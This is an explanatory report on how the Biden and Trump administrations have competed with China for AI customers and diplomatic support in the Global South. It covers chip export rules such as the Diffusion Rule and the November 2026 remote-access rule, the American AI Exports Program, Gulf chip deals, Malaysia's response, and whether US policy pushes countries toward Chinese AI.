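# How the Biden and Trump administrations have competed with China for the Global South on AI

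## What the United States and China are competing for

The United States and China are competing over whose artificial intelligence (AI) developing countries will use, and whose side those countries will take when governments argue about rules for it. In January 2025, in its last days, Joe Biden's administration issued a worldwide licensing system for the advanced chips on which AI runs. Donald Trump's administration dropped that system, began to promote exports of American AI, resisted a larger role for the United Nations in governing the technology, and in November 2026 added chip controls on five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia. Critics have said that each of these choices drives countries toward China.

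### Who counts as the Global South

*A Closer Look at the Global South* (Hogan and Patrick, 2024) traces the term "Global South" to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who wrote in 1969 of countries that the rich North dominated politically and economically. Governments had already organised around that grievance. States that refused to join either side in the Cold War founded the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961, and seventy-seven developing countries formed the Group of 77 in 1964 to press for their own industry and less dependence on raw material exports.

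The Global South has no official membership list. The closest equivalent is UNCTAD's *Country classification*, a statistical grouping by the UN's trade and development body. Its developing economies are, broadly, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. That includes Singapore, the rich Gulf monarchies and China. The Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South* gives the region 85 percent of the world's population and 40 percent of its economic output. The population figure can only be that high if it includes China.

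By mid-2025, the United States was already competing hard for the Global South if the term includes the Gulf, but its effort elsewhere was thin. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, treat Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) separately, and complain that US officials had courted these two while mostly overlooking Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and similar countries. The Indian strategist C. Raja Mohan, whom Hogan and Patrick quote, objects that the label "Global South" "denies agency to individual countries by treating them as one bloc". His objection has some force here, because these governments want different things and have very different bargaining power.

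### Chips, models and votes

AI reaches users through several layers of technology, together known as the AI stack. *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, by Leicht, sets out the five layers listed in Trump's export order of July 2025: hardware (chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services), data pipelines and labelling, models, security for those models, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. A country can buy all five together as a full-stack package or buy each from a different supplier.

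Advanced chips are the scarcest layer. In July 2025, Lu and Winter-Levy wrote that only the United States could export them in large quantities, because export controls on chipmaking tools had left Chinese firms unable to meet even domestic demand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 59 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centers. Once a data center is running, changing suppliers requires new infrastructure, new software and retrained staff, so the company that builds first may keep its customer for a long time. A supplier can also cut off computing power, which appeals to American officials and worries buyers.

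Competition over models is more about influence. Lu and Winter-Levy argue that a model widely used in schools or government offices could slant what people read about China or the United States without repeating any propaganda, even if users download it and run it themselves. They present this as a possibility, not a measured effect. The commercial benefits are easier to see. Sales abroad pay for research at home, and wide use helps a company improve its products.

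Votes matter because developing countries hold most seats in the UN General Assembly, where AI has become one of the main subjects. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in September 2026 addressed AI. Five delegations had addressed it four years earlier.

*South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes Global South governments, from Nairobi to Jakarta, that see AI mainly as a practical tool for development, public services and economic competitiveness. They are mostly buying technology for these purposes, and siding with the United States or China is incidental.

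A country can be "aligned" with the United States in three senses. Its companies and ministries may use American AI technology. Its government may accept American security conditions, such as keeping chips out of Chinese hands or removing equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from sensitive networks. Its diplomats may support American positions on AI rules. A country may be aligned in some senses and not others, so it can run Chinese models on American chips and vote with neither government.

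Saudi Arabia has wanted American chips and faced US restrictions on buying them. Meanwhile, *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) reported that the country had expanded joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer. During the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, countries voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on military AI. Saudi Arabia abstained, while the United States, Russia and North Korea voted against it.

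### Three aims of American export policy

Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorted the American debate into three strategies, each with a different aim: control of the technology, sales of American products, or leverage over other governments.

Supporters of control want the most powerful systems, and the hardware needed to build them, to stay in the United States and a few close allies. They argue that a data center in a half-friendly state gives the host government physical access to model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. They also argue that the government might seize the whole facility once AI became important enough, and cite Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as one precedent. Some add that a race among three or four AI powers would leave less room for safety testing than a race between two.

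Supporters of promotion want to sell widely and soon. (Winter-Levy's 2024 paper calls this "diffusion", though the Biden rule of that name was largely a control measure.) They point out that American limits on satellite exports may have helped foreign competitors grow, and that Britain's attempt to hoard textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly shrank the market for British firms. Promotion can be combined with controls. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* proposed adding financing, training and trade agreements abroad to the existing controls, partly to limit China's ability to take new markets.

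The two camps disagree largely because they expect AI to change the world at different speeds. If decisive breakthroughs are a few years off and will come suddenly, delaying rivals even briefly may justify losing a great deal of business. If AI instead spreads over decades, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, and export controls will mainly drive customers away.

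The third strategy trades access for concessions. These may concern AI itself, such as security standards for data centers, or other matters, such as tariffs, military bases, or votes at the UN. Its weakness is that officials must correctly guess how much the other government values American technology. Asking too little gives away a strategic asset for minor favors, while asking too much may drive the other government away, perhaps to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, add that staffing is also a problem. Four US agencies can each vote to deny a license or attach conditions, and the Biden administration needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

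Which aim came first under Biden is debatable. Winter-Levy wrote in December 2024 that the administration had "seemingly gravitated" toward leverage. Five months later, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called the finished Diffusion Rule a compromise among all three aims. Still, control seems to have mattered most, because the rule reserved the largest computing clusters for the United States and its close allies. Other governments could bargain for more chips, but the rule set out no way for them to join the favoured group.

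Trump's administration put promotion first. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the program that the July 2025 order launched as an effort to strengthen the United States as the world's supplier of AI. But the administration kept its other aims. Leicht notes that its deal with the UAE included an obligation not to switch to Chinese technology, which is a plain form of leverage. The administration returned to control in November 2026 with a chip rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In announcing that rule, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, still said it was committed to global adoption of American technology.

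### What China offers

China offers free models, Huawei hardware and state loans. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run for the price of the computing power. Lu and Winter-Levy found that nearly all American models of similar quality were closed. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, though that claim may be somewhat exaggerated. DeepSeek's models can run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which are worse than the best chips from the American designer Nvidia but good enough for much routine work. In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud firms typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Chinese state banks lend for data centers and telecoms networks without demanding economic or political reform, although they may expect some foreign-policy favors in return.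 Chinese firms will also often build locally where American investors see too little demand. The main weakness of China's offer is its limited supply of advanced chips.

### The push claim in four premises

The critics' charge that American policy moves other countries toward China, the push claim for short, sounds like a single statement. It rests on four:

1. The policy makes the American offer worse or less reliable.
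2. China has a usable substitute.
3. The country would switch to it, rather than bargain, wait or use both.
4. Using Chinese technology brings the country closer to China on rules and politics.

US policies might damage the American offer in different ways. Chip limits withhold goods, and opposition to UN talks withholds a voice in the rules. Promotion can put buyers off through the conditions attached to it. Leicht warned that contract terms against switching to Chinese suppliers could alienate governments that care about their independence. Delay can also do harm. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that while Microsoft waited for licenses to ship equipment for its partnership with G42, the Chinese government cited the delay as evidence of American arrogance and unreliability. By then, however, G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, so the policy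 that annoyed it may also have moved it away from China.

The second premise is much stronger for models than for chips. A ministry can already download a good Chinese model, but a company that wants tens of thousands of advanced chips has had few suppliers outside the United States. In autumn 2025, Leicht thought a Chinese export platform for AI was still a few years away. In February 2026, *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, found that the American lead was narrowing but still urged the United States to win customers "before China can offer a credible alternative". For this premise, the date of a policy therefore matters as well as its content.

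Governments may rarely switch outright between the United States and China. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* describes governments that draw on American start-ups and technical innovation in agriculture while taking infrastructure, training and applied research from China. Indonesia prefers the United States as a security partner but let Huawei help build its telecoms networks. Lu and Winter-Levy expect large countries to keep hedging like this. They think that if American officials insisted on exclusivity, the United States might have to settle for partners the size of Costa Rica or Uruguay.

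The evidence is thinnest for the last premise. Plausible mechanisms include loans with unspoken expectations and Chinese technical standards that come with a data center. The Atlantic Council also points to a declaration that China adopted with fifty-three African nations in September 2024, which it sees as part of a strategy to spread China's model of AI governance. But nearly every government in Africa joined that declaration, whatever technology it was using, so the declaration cannot show that the technology produced the agreement. If the first three premises hold and this one fails, American companies still lose sales, but the political part of the charge is wrong.

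The claim that US restrictions push countries toward Chinese AI is also a claim about what would have happened without them, so a country's use of Chinese AI does not prove it. A health ministry that picks a Chinese model because it is free and works in the local language would probably have picked it under any American chip policy. Saudi Arabia made deals with Chinese firms while it faced US chip restrictions, which fits the claim but does not show that the restrictions caused the deals. Better evidence would be a buyer that changed its plans after a US decision, or similar countries that made different choices under different US rules. Nor does a country that stayed with American suppliers disprove the claim, because it might have bought more from them under a different policy.

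### Main events, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 2025: the Biden administration issues the Diffusion Rule.
- May 2025: BIS, now under Trump, announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- 23 July 2025: Trump's Executive Order 14320 launches the AI Exports Program.
- 21 October 2025: the deadline for establishing that program.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- 19 November 2026: a new BIS rule takes effect, removing most of the Diffusion Rule and adding license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.
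- 25 November 2026: a UN committee approves a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after US and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

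## Limits on chip exports, from the Diffusion Rule to November 2026

The Diffusion Rule required a US license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions for close allies and small orders, and capped how many chips most other countries could receive. BIS issued it in January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, with Trump in office, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, but the rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when different limits replaced it.

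### How the Diffusion Rule worked

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that any advanced chip or model sent abroad might end up in China, but accepted that American developers might need large data centers abroad to keep their lead. The rule would allow exports of ordinary quantities of chips but keep the largest clusters, which can train the most advanced models, in low-risk countries. The Bureau wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models before such clusters spread worldwide. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

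Commentators call the rule's three groups of countries tiers. Tier 1 was eighteen close allies, mostly in Western Europe but also including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license once they had certified how they would use them. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Sudan and Somalia, and BIS would normally refuse licenses for them. Tier 2 was every other country, including India, Malaysia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and most of Africa. Poland, Switzerland and Israel were also in tier 2, so the tiers did not simply separate rich countries from poor ones, but no country in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or the Gulf was in tier 1.

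BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, converts the country cap into about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which implies about 60,000 TPP for each. The main limits for tier 2 then come out as follows:

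| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In GB300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,000 |
| Approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 10,600 |
| Approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 84,400 |

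Small orders needed no license and did not count toward a country's cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve larger orders until the country reached its cap, and refuse them afterwards. Approved companies had their own allowances, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that their chips did not count toward the host country's cap. A country could therefore end up with far more than 49,900 H100s if enough of its data center operators won approval. BIS set the company allowances to keep each operator about a year behind the cluster size that BIS thought necessary for the most advanced models.

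As a condition of approval, the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required companies to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, report joint ventures with Chinese firms, vet staff for past work for the Chinese state, and use server rooms without windows. One passage made approval of a tier 2 company depend on an agreement between its government and the United States, but another made such an agreement optional.

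American cloud companies could get a single approval for the whole world, but they had to keep at least 50 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and at least 75 percent in the United States and tier 1 countries combined. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one tier 2 country.

The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending them abroad would require a license, except for trusted companies from tier 1, and BIS would normally refuse licenses to companies based outside tier 1. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models no more capable than the best open-weight model, so a strong Chinese open-weight release could have loosened the American restriction. People in tier 2 countries could still use American models over the internet, which the rule did not newly limit.

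### From non-enforcement to the November 2026 rule

In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued a press release on rescinding the Diffusion Rule. Accounts often treat the release as a repeal. Its web version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said that it had "initiated" one. In reply to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Commerce said in January 2026 that it had only begun the process. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The administration had drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026.

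Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule folded that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide one. When Commerce stopped enforcing the new requirement while it was still law, exporters could argue that the old one had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the old requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to obtain high-end chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

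That guidance dealt with chips that Chinese-owned companies bought. These companies could also rent computing power from other owners' data centers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November, was aimed mainly at such rentals. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 200 GB300s. The threshold applies to the combined total for data centers that are networked to work as one. Operators that were already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. BIS presented the rule as an extension of existing controls, although Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of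 earlier rentals contestable.

The same rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the caps and the control on model weights. It also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to five countries that BIS considers unusually likely to let chips through to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

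License requirements from 2023 returned for a group of countries that includes the Gulf monarchies. India and most African countries, which the Diffusion Rule would have capped, now face no country-wide requirement. Brazil and India were in the same tier in January 2025 but are under different rules today, so comparing what their companies buy over the next few years may give better evidence of the effect of chip limits than anything available so far.

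### A Malaysian data center under three sets of rules

A data center in Malaysia with 20,000 GB300s, at 60,000 TPP each, would have a total of 1.2 billion TPP, about one and a half times the Diffusion Rule's cap for the whole country.

| Rules | Malaysian owner | US owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion Rule as written | Over the country cap, so possible only with approved status or a US–Malaysia agreement | No separate license if the company had worldwide approval and stayed within 7 percent, or had approval for Malaysia alone |
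| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | No license | No license |
| Since 19 November 2026 | License required | No license, but the exporter must report the sale |

Under the Diffusion Rule as written, the Malaysian company's best route was approved status. The allowance for an approved company reached 1.27 billion TPP in the third quarter of 2025, just enough for this project. An agreement between the U.S. and Malaysian governments could have doubled the country cap to 1.58 billion, but this data center would have taken three-quarters of it. Without approved status or an agreement, the company could have built about two-thirds of what it planned, and only if nobody else in Malaysia was using the country cap.

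If the owner was American, 1.2 billion TPP could be at most 7 percent of its total, so the company needed at least 17 billion TPP worldwide, or about 286,000 GB300s. One of the largest cloud companies could probably meet that requirement. A smaller American firm could not, but it could apply for approval in Malaysia alone, with the same allowance as a Malaysian company. Without either kind of approval, it would have needed a license, and its chips would have counted against Malaysia's cap.

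Non-enforcement removed these obstacles. The main exception was for buyers with a Chinese parent company. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* stresses that exporters could not go by the buyer's location alone, in Malaysia or anywhere else. Since November 2026, the Malaysian company has needed a license for any of the 20,000 chips, while an American company building the same data center in Malaysia does not need one. Either company triggers the remote-access control if it lets Chinese customers use more than about 1 percent of the chips.

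### Did the limits make American technology less attractive?

The caps clearly made the American offer worse for some buyers. Tier 2 contained well over a hundred countries, and each had the same cap of 49,900 H100s, so India got the same allocation as Costa Rica. The cap constrained India, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, which had or wanted very large data centers, but it was probably far more than anyone intended to install in most African countries before 2028.

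The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the rule's small-order exemption, and called the new treatment of these orders an improvement on the status quo. That was true for buyers in the Gulf, who had needed licenses since 2023, but not for buyers in countries like Malaysia or Brazil, who had generally needed no license.

Critics at CSIS and the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, thought the rule would drive customers away. CSIS was particularly concerned that governments in the middle tier would resent their placement. The Trump administration took up this complaint in May 2025, when Commerce objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected on more commercial grounds in a published comment. It argued that American developers need users all over the world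 because data on how people use their models feeds back into research.

American partners and allies did resent the rule, and Morrison Foerster mentions their protests before Commerce dropped it. But Commerce's objection to the rule now applies to its own policy, which singles out five countries by name and favors American companies inside them. The same administration had eased sales of some chips to China in January 2026, on conditions that include limiting shipments of a product to half the volume sold to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Given those sales, officials in Jakarta or Brasília may reasonably question why the United States needs to monitor their companies.

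The main reply to the push claim is that chips were being diverted. When it issued the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. Malaysia's government is investigating alleged re-exports. This is a good argument for some control, but it does not answer the push claim, because the United States can still lose customers over a justified restriction. Diversion is more relevant to how broad the controls should be. A cap on every tier 2 country restricted many buyers who had nothing to do with diversion, whereas the remote-access control applies only to data centers that serve Chinese companies. The license requirement for the five countries is narrower than the cap but broader than the remote-access control.

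It is doubtful that the Diffusion Rule itself did much harm, because nobody ever had to comply with its caps. Any customers the United States lost because of it must have left in anticipation, during the four months between its publication and the May 2025 announcement that it would be rescinded. That is very little time to redesign a large data center around another supplier's chips. The uncertainty that followed may have done more harm, because buyers could not know until November 2026 what would replace the rule.

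### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

A buyer who is refused Nvidia chips can turn to China only if China has chips to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them inside China. Even if each chip matched an H100, which is a generous assumption, the Malaysian data center above would need about 76,000 of them, more than a third of those 200,000.

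Kessler had an interest in making export controls look effective, and the estimate is for 2025. Huawei's output has probably grown since, so the figure doesn't show how many chips it could export in 2026. But Lu and Winter-Levy in July 2025 and FAI in February 2026 reached similar conclusions. Exports depend on how many chips are left after Chinese buyers take their share, so a large rise in production might not mean many more for Malaysia. Huawei could still supply several small national projects of a few thousand chips each for political reasons, even during a shortage at home, but the Diffusion Rule would not have restricted most such projects anyway.

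CSIS argued that governments that resented the caps could turn to open-source models, many of the best of which are Chinese. This argument is stronger than its one about hardware, because no chip rule stops anyone from downloading a model. But open models also need chips to run. A Malaysian company that cannot get enough Nvidia hardware has less computing power for both Chinese and American models, so the cap gives it no direct reason to switch. It might still prefer an open model because it is cheap to run or because a foreign government cannot withdraw it, but open models had these advantages before the Diffusion Rule and kept them after it ended.

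CSIS also raised the possibility of a "Third Way", in which countries avoid relying on either the United States or China. American companies would lose from this without Chinese ones gaining, so it does not fit well with the claim that export limits push countries toward China. Avoiding both would also be hard with hardware, since the Diffusion Rule covered chips made abroad with American technology, and the November 2026 rule kept that worldwide reach.

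The Diffusion Rule also gave companies a reason to drop Chinese suppliers. A tier 2 company that wanted more chips than its country's cap allowed had to remove Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain. G42 had reportedly made a similar choice about its Huawei equipment before the rule existed. No one knows whether many companies would have done the same to gain approved status, because enforcement stopped before the system could be tried.

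### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia has a lot to lose from the November 2026 rule. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), the country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Its first reaction was to comply. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data center operators should follow it. He also asked Washington for clarification. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Malaysia officially received the requirements.

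Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce American controls without knowing who had bought the chips, and he asked the United States for the names of companies importing them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported. He accepted the rule where it burdens Malaysia least, since American companies are exempt from the new license requirement. The dispute is over all other companies, including Malaysian and Chinese ones.

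Malaysia appears to be bargaining, since a government preparing to replace Nvidia with Huawei would have little reason to ask Washington for a list of Nvidia's customers. Critics of the push claim would also expect bargaining from a country with billions of dollars of American hardware already installed and no comparable supply from China. But two weeks is too short to show where operators will buy chips for the next data centers, and Malaysia's choice may be a poor guide to Brazil's or Indonesia's.

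Malaysia's compliance does not mean that it agrees with the policy. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, further chip controls or a lower standing in the US export system. A government under that threat might cooperate now but still look for suppliers that cannot threaten it this way, once any have enough chips to sell.

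## Promotion of American AI exports since July 2025

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI products American officials would promote to foreign buyers, under a program Trump had ordered in July 2025. The same day, the department issued the chip rule that singled out Malaysia and four other countries.

The American AI Exports Program grew out of the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, explains that the plan called for exporting the whole American AI stack so that other countries would not turn to America's rivals, which in practice meant China. IFP points out that the plan also recognized the danger that exporting large amounts of computing power could give other countries new military capabilities.

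Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directed the Commerce Department to invite consortia of companies to propose full-stack AI packages for export. Commerce would choose among the proposals after consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. The chosen consortia would get federal financing, faster export licensing and diplomatic help.

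The Biden administration seems to have had no comparable program. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, observes that the United States had long concentrated on building better AI and paid less attention to spreading it. Biden's officials worked on individual deals, such as Microsoft's partnership with G42, and probably also prepared some of Trump's first big agreements. According to IFP, American officials spent a year on the UAE agreements before Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and Biden was president for most of that year.

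The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion in deals since Trump took office, compared with $73.4 billion over the same period of Biden's term. Those totals cover every industry, so they are weak evidence about AI exports.

### What a consortium must offer and what it gets

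The International Trade Administration, the branch of Commerce that runs the program, published the rules in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A consortium must cover all five layers of the stack, from chips to applications, although a customer can later choose to buy only some of them. The largest supplier by value in each layer must be a member. An American company leads the group as its "anchor member", and the American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot take that role.

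Each package must also meet tests of origin:

- American content should make up at least 51 percent of the value of the hardware.
- Americans should own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the AI model. An open-weight model from a friendly country can also qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, but a Chinese one cannot.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from, or be under the control of, a "country of concern" such as China.

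Commerce can relax the first two tests for what it calls National Champion Enterprises. These are foreign companies that act as the main hardware supplier or provide the model, but only in packages for their home country. An Emirati developer could therefore supply a closed model for a package sold in the UAE, but not for one sold in Kenya.

The call bans Chinese technology from the package but sets no similar condition for the customer. A ministry could buy an American package, keep its Huawei equipment and continue using Alibaba's Qwen models elsewhere, unless its own contract or a separate agreement with Washington forbade this. The program therefore requires less of buyers than the Diffusion Rule required of approved companies.

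Commerce approves any eligible package that it considers to be in the national interest. It looks at compliance with the program's rules, the aims of Trump's order, national security and cybersecurity standards, but it uses no scoring formula and does not limit the number of packages it can approve.

Approval, which the U.S. Department of Commerce calls designation, puts a package on a "menu" that American officials present to foreign governments and companies. It can also bring introductions to foreign officials and faster review of export licenses, which BIS can still refuse. The department's *AI Consortia* page advertises "priority access to federal financing", but the call for proposals offers only priority referrals to federal lenders, which still apply their own standards.

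Federal financing is small compared with the industry's own spending. IFP estimates that the two most likely lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, have about $305 billion between them to spend over six years on everything they finance, including energy and transport. The largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Federal loans are unlikely to change Microsoft's plans much, but a loan guarantee could make a package affordable for a poorer buyer, and insurance against expropriation could persuade a smaller American company to enter a risky market.

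### From launch to the first 33 consortia

On 21 October 2025, the deadline in Trump's order, the Commerce Department announced that it was implementing the program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* page. But it started by asking companies for comments, and in November it extended the comment period. It accepted proposals only from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) confirmed in July that companies had submitted 78 applications. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), but GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more. The total measures only how many American companies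 wanted to sell, since a proposal did not need to name a buyer.

Commerce had intended to decide within about eleven weeks of receiving a complete proposal, or by late September for the last of them, but it announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 companies leading them, including Microsoft and IBM, and notes that selection is not an export contract. Commerce now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that a second track opened on 30 November. Companies can use it to seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers.

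The program's first advertised project was a data center in South Korea. In November 2026, the White House said the program would also supply American AI clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia and a $1 billion data center to Brunei, according to *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026). No designated package seems to have reached a customer in the Global South by early December.

That announcement, which included Malaysia, came four days after the chip rule took effect. The rule burdens Malaysian companies but exempts American ones. Together, the two policies encourage Malaysia to rent its AI from American companies instead of owning the chips.

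### Gulf chip deals and Pax Silica

The largest approved chip sales have come through agreements with individual governments, outside the program. Trump announced AI deals during his Gulf visit in May 2025, but Commerce did not authorize chip sales to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia until that November, according to Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Qatar's deal came a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement for up to 300,000 chips, two-thirds of them for data centers that American companies will run.

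| Buyer | Date of approval or deal | Maximum number of chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G42 (UAE) | November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| QAI, Qatar's national AI company | November 2026 | 100,000 through 2028, type unspecified |
| American companies in Qatar | November 2026 | 200,000 through 2028, type unspecified |

G42 alone has permission for more than twice as many chips as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for the whole UAE, although the rule would also have let G42 seek a separate company allowance.

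Both sets of approvals come with conditions. G42 and Humain must meet security and reporting requirements, according to Air Freight News' *Statement on UAE and Saudi chip exports* (2025). Qatar must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who the customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. The UAE's agreement includes a promise to avoid Chinese technology, but Commerce's announcement of the Qatar deal does not mention one.

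The Gulf deals show that the United States can sell a great deal of hardware to non-aligned governments, but they are a poor model for Kenya or Indonesia. IFP notes that the Gulf buyers were few and rich and already had favorable regulations, and it doubts that American officials could negotiate as intensively with dozens of countries.

Some of this computing power may still serve poorer countries. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) counts the Gulf states and India, alongside China, among the suppliers giving Global South countries new choices. An African government might then use American chips through an Emirati company, without dealing with the US government.

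Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025, covers AI supply chains, including critical minerals, chip components and energy. Ten governments, including India, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE, signed a Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). No African or Latin American government signed, and neither did Indonesia or Malaysia. The declaration does not name China but objects to economic coercion and unauthorized transfers of technology.

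Pax Silica's signatories proposed five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security, but did not settle how to carry out their commitments. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish that any of it had been spent. The department has also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama.

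Membership did not ease chip controls on Singapore, which signed the declaration one day before the Commerce Department named it in the new chip rule. The Commerce Department apparently viewed Singapore with suspicion even though the State Department considered it a trusted partner.

### Which countries should the program court?

A month after the call appeared, Winter-Levy and Tawil criticized it in Just Security's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* for naming no target countries. They argued that companies left to choose their own markets would mostly propose deals they were going to make anyway, and the government would then take the credit. They gave the South Korean data center as an early sign, since South Korea is a close ally where American companies already sell plenty. They propose judging the program by whether federal support changes what happens.

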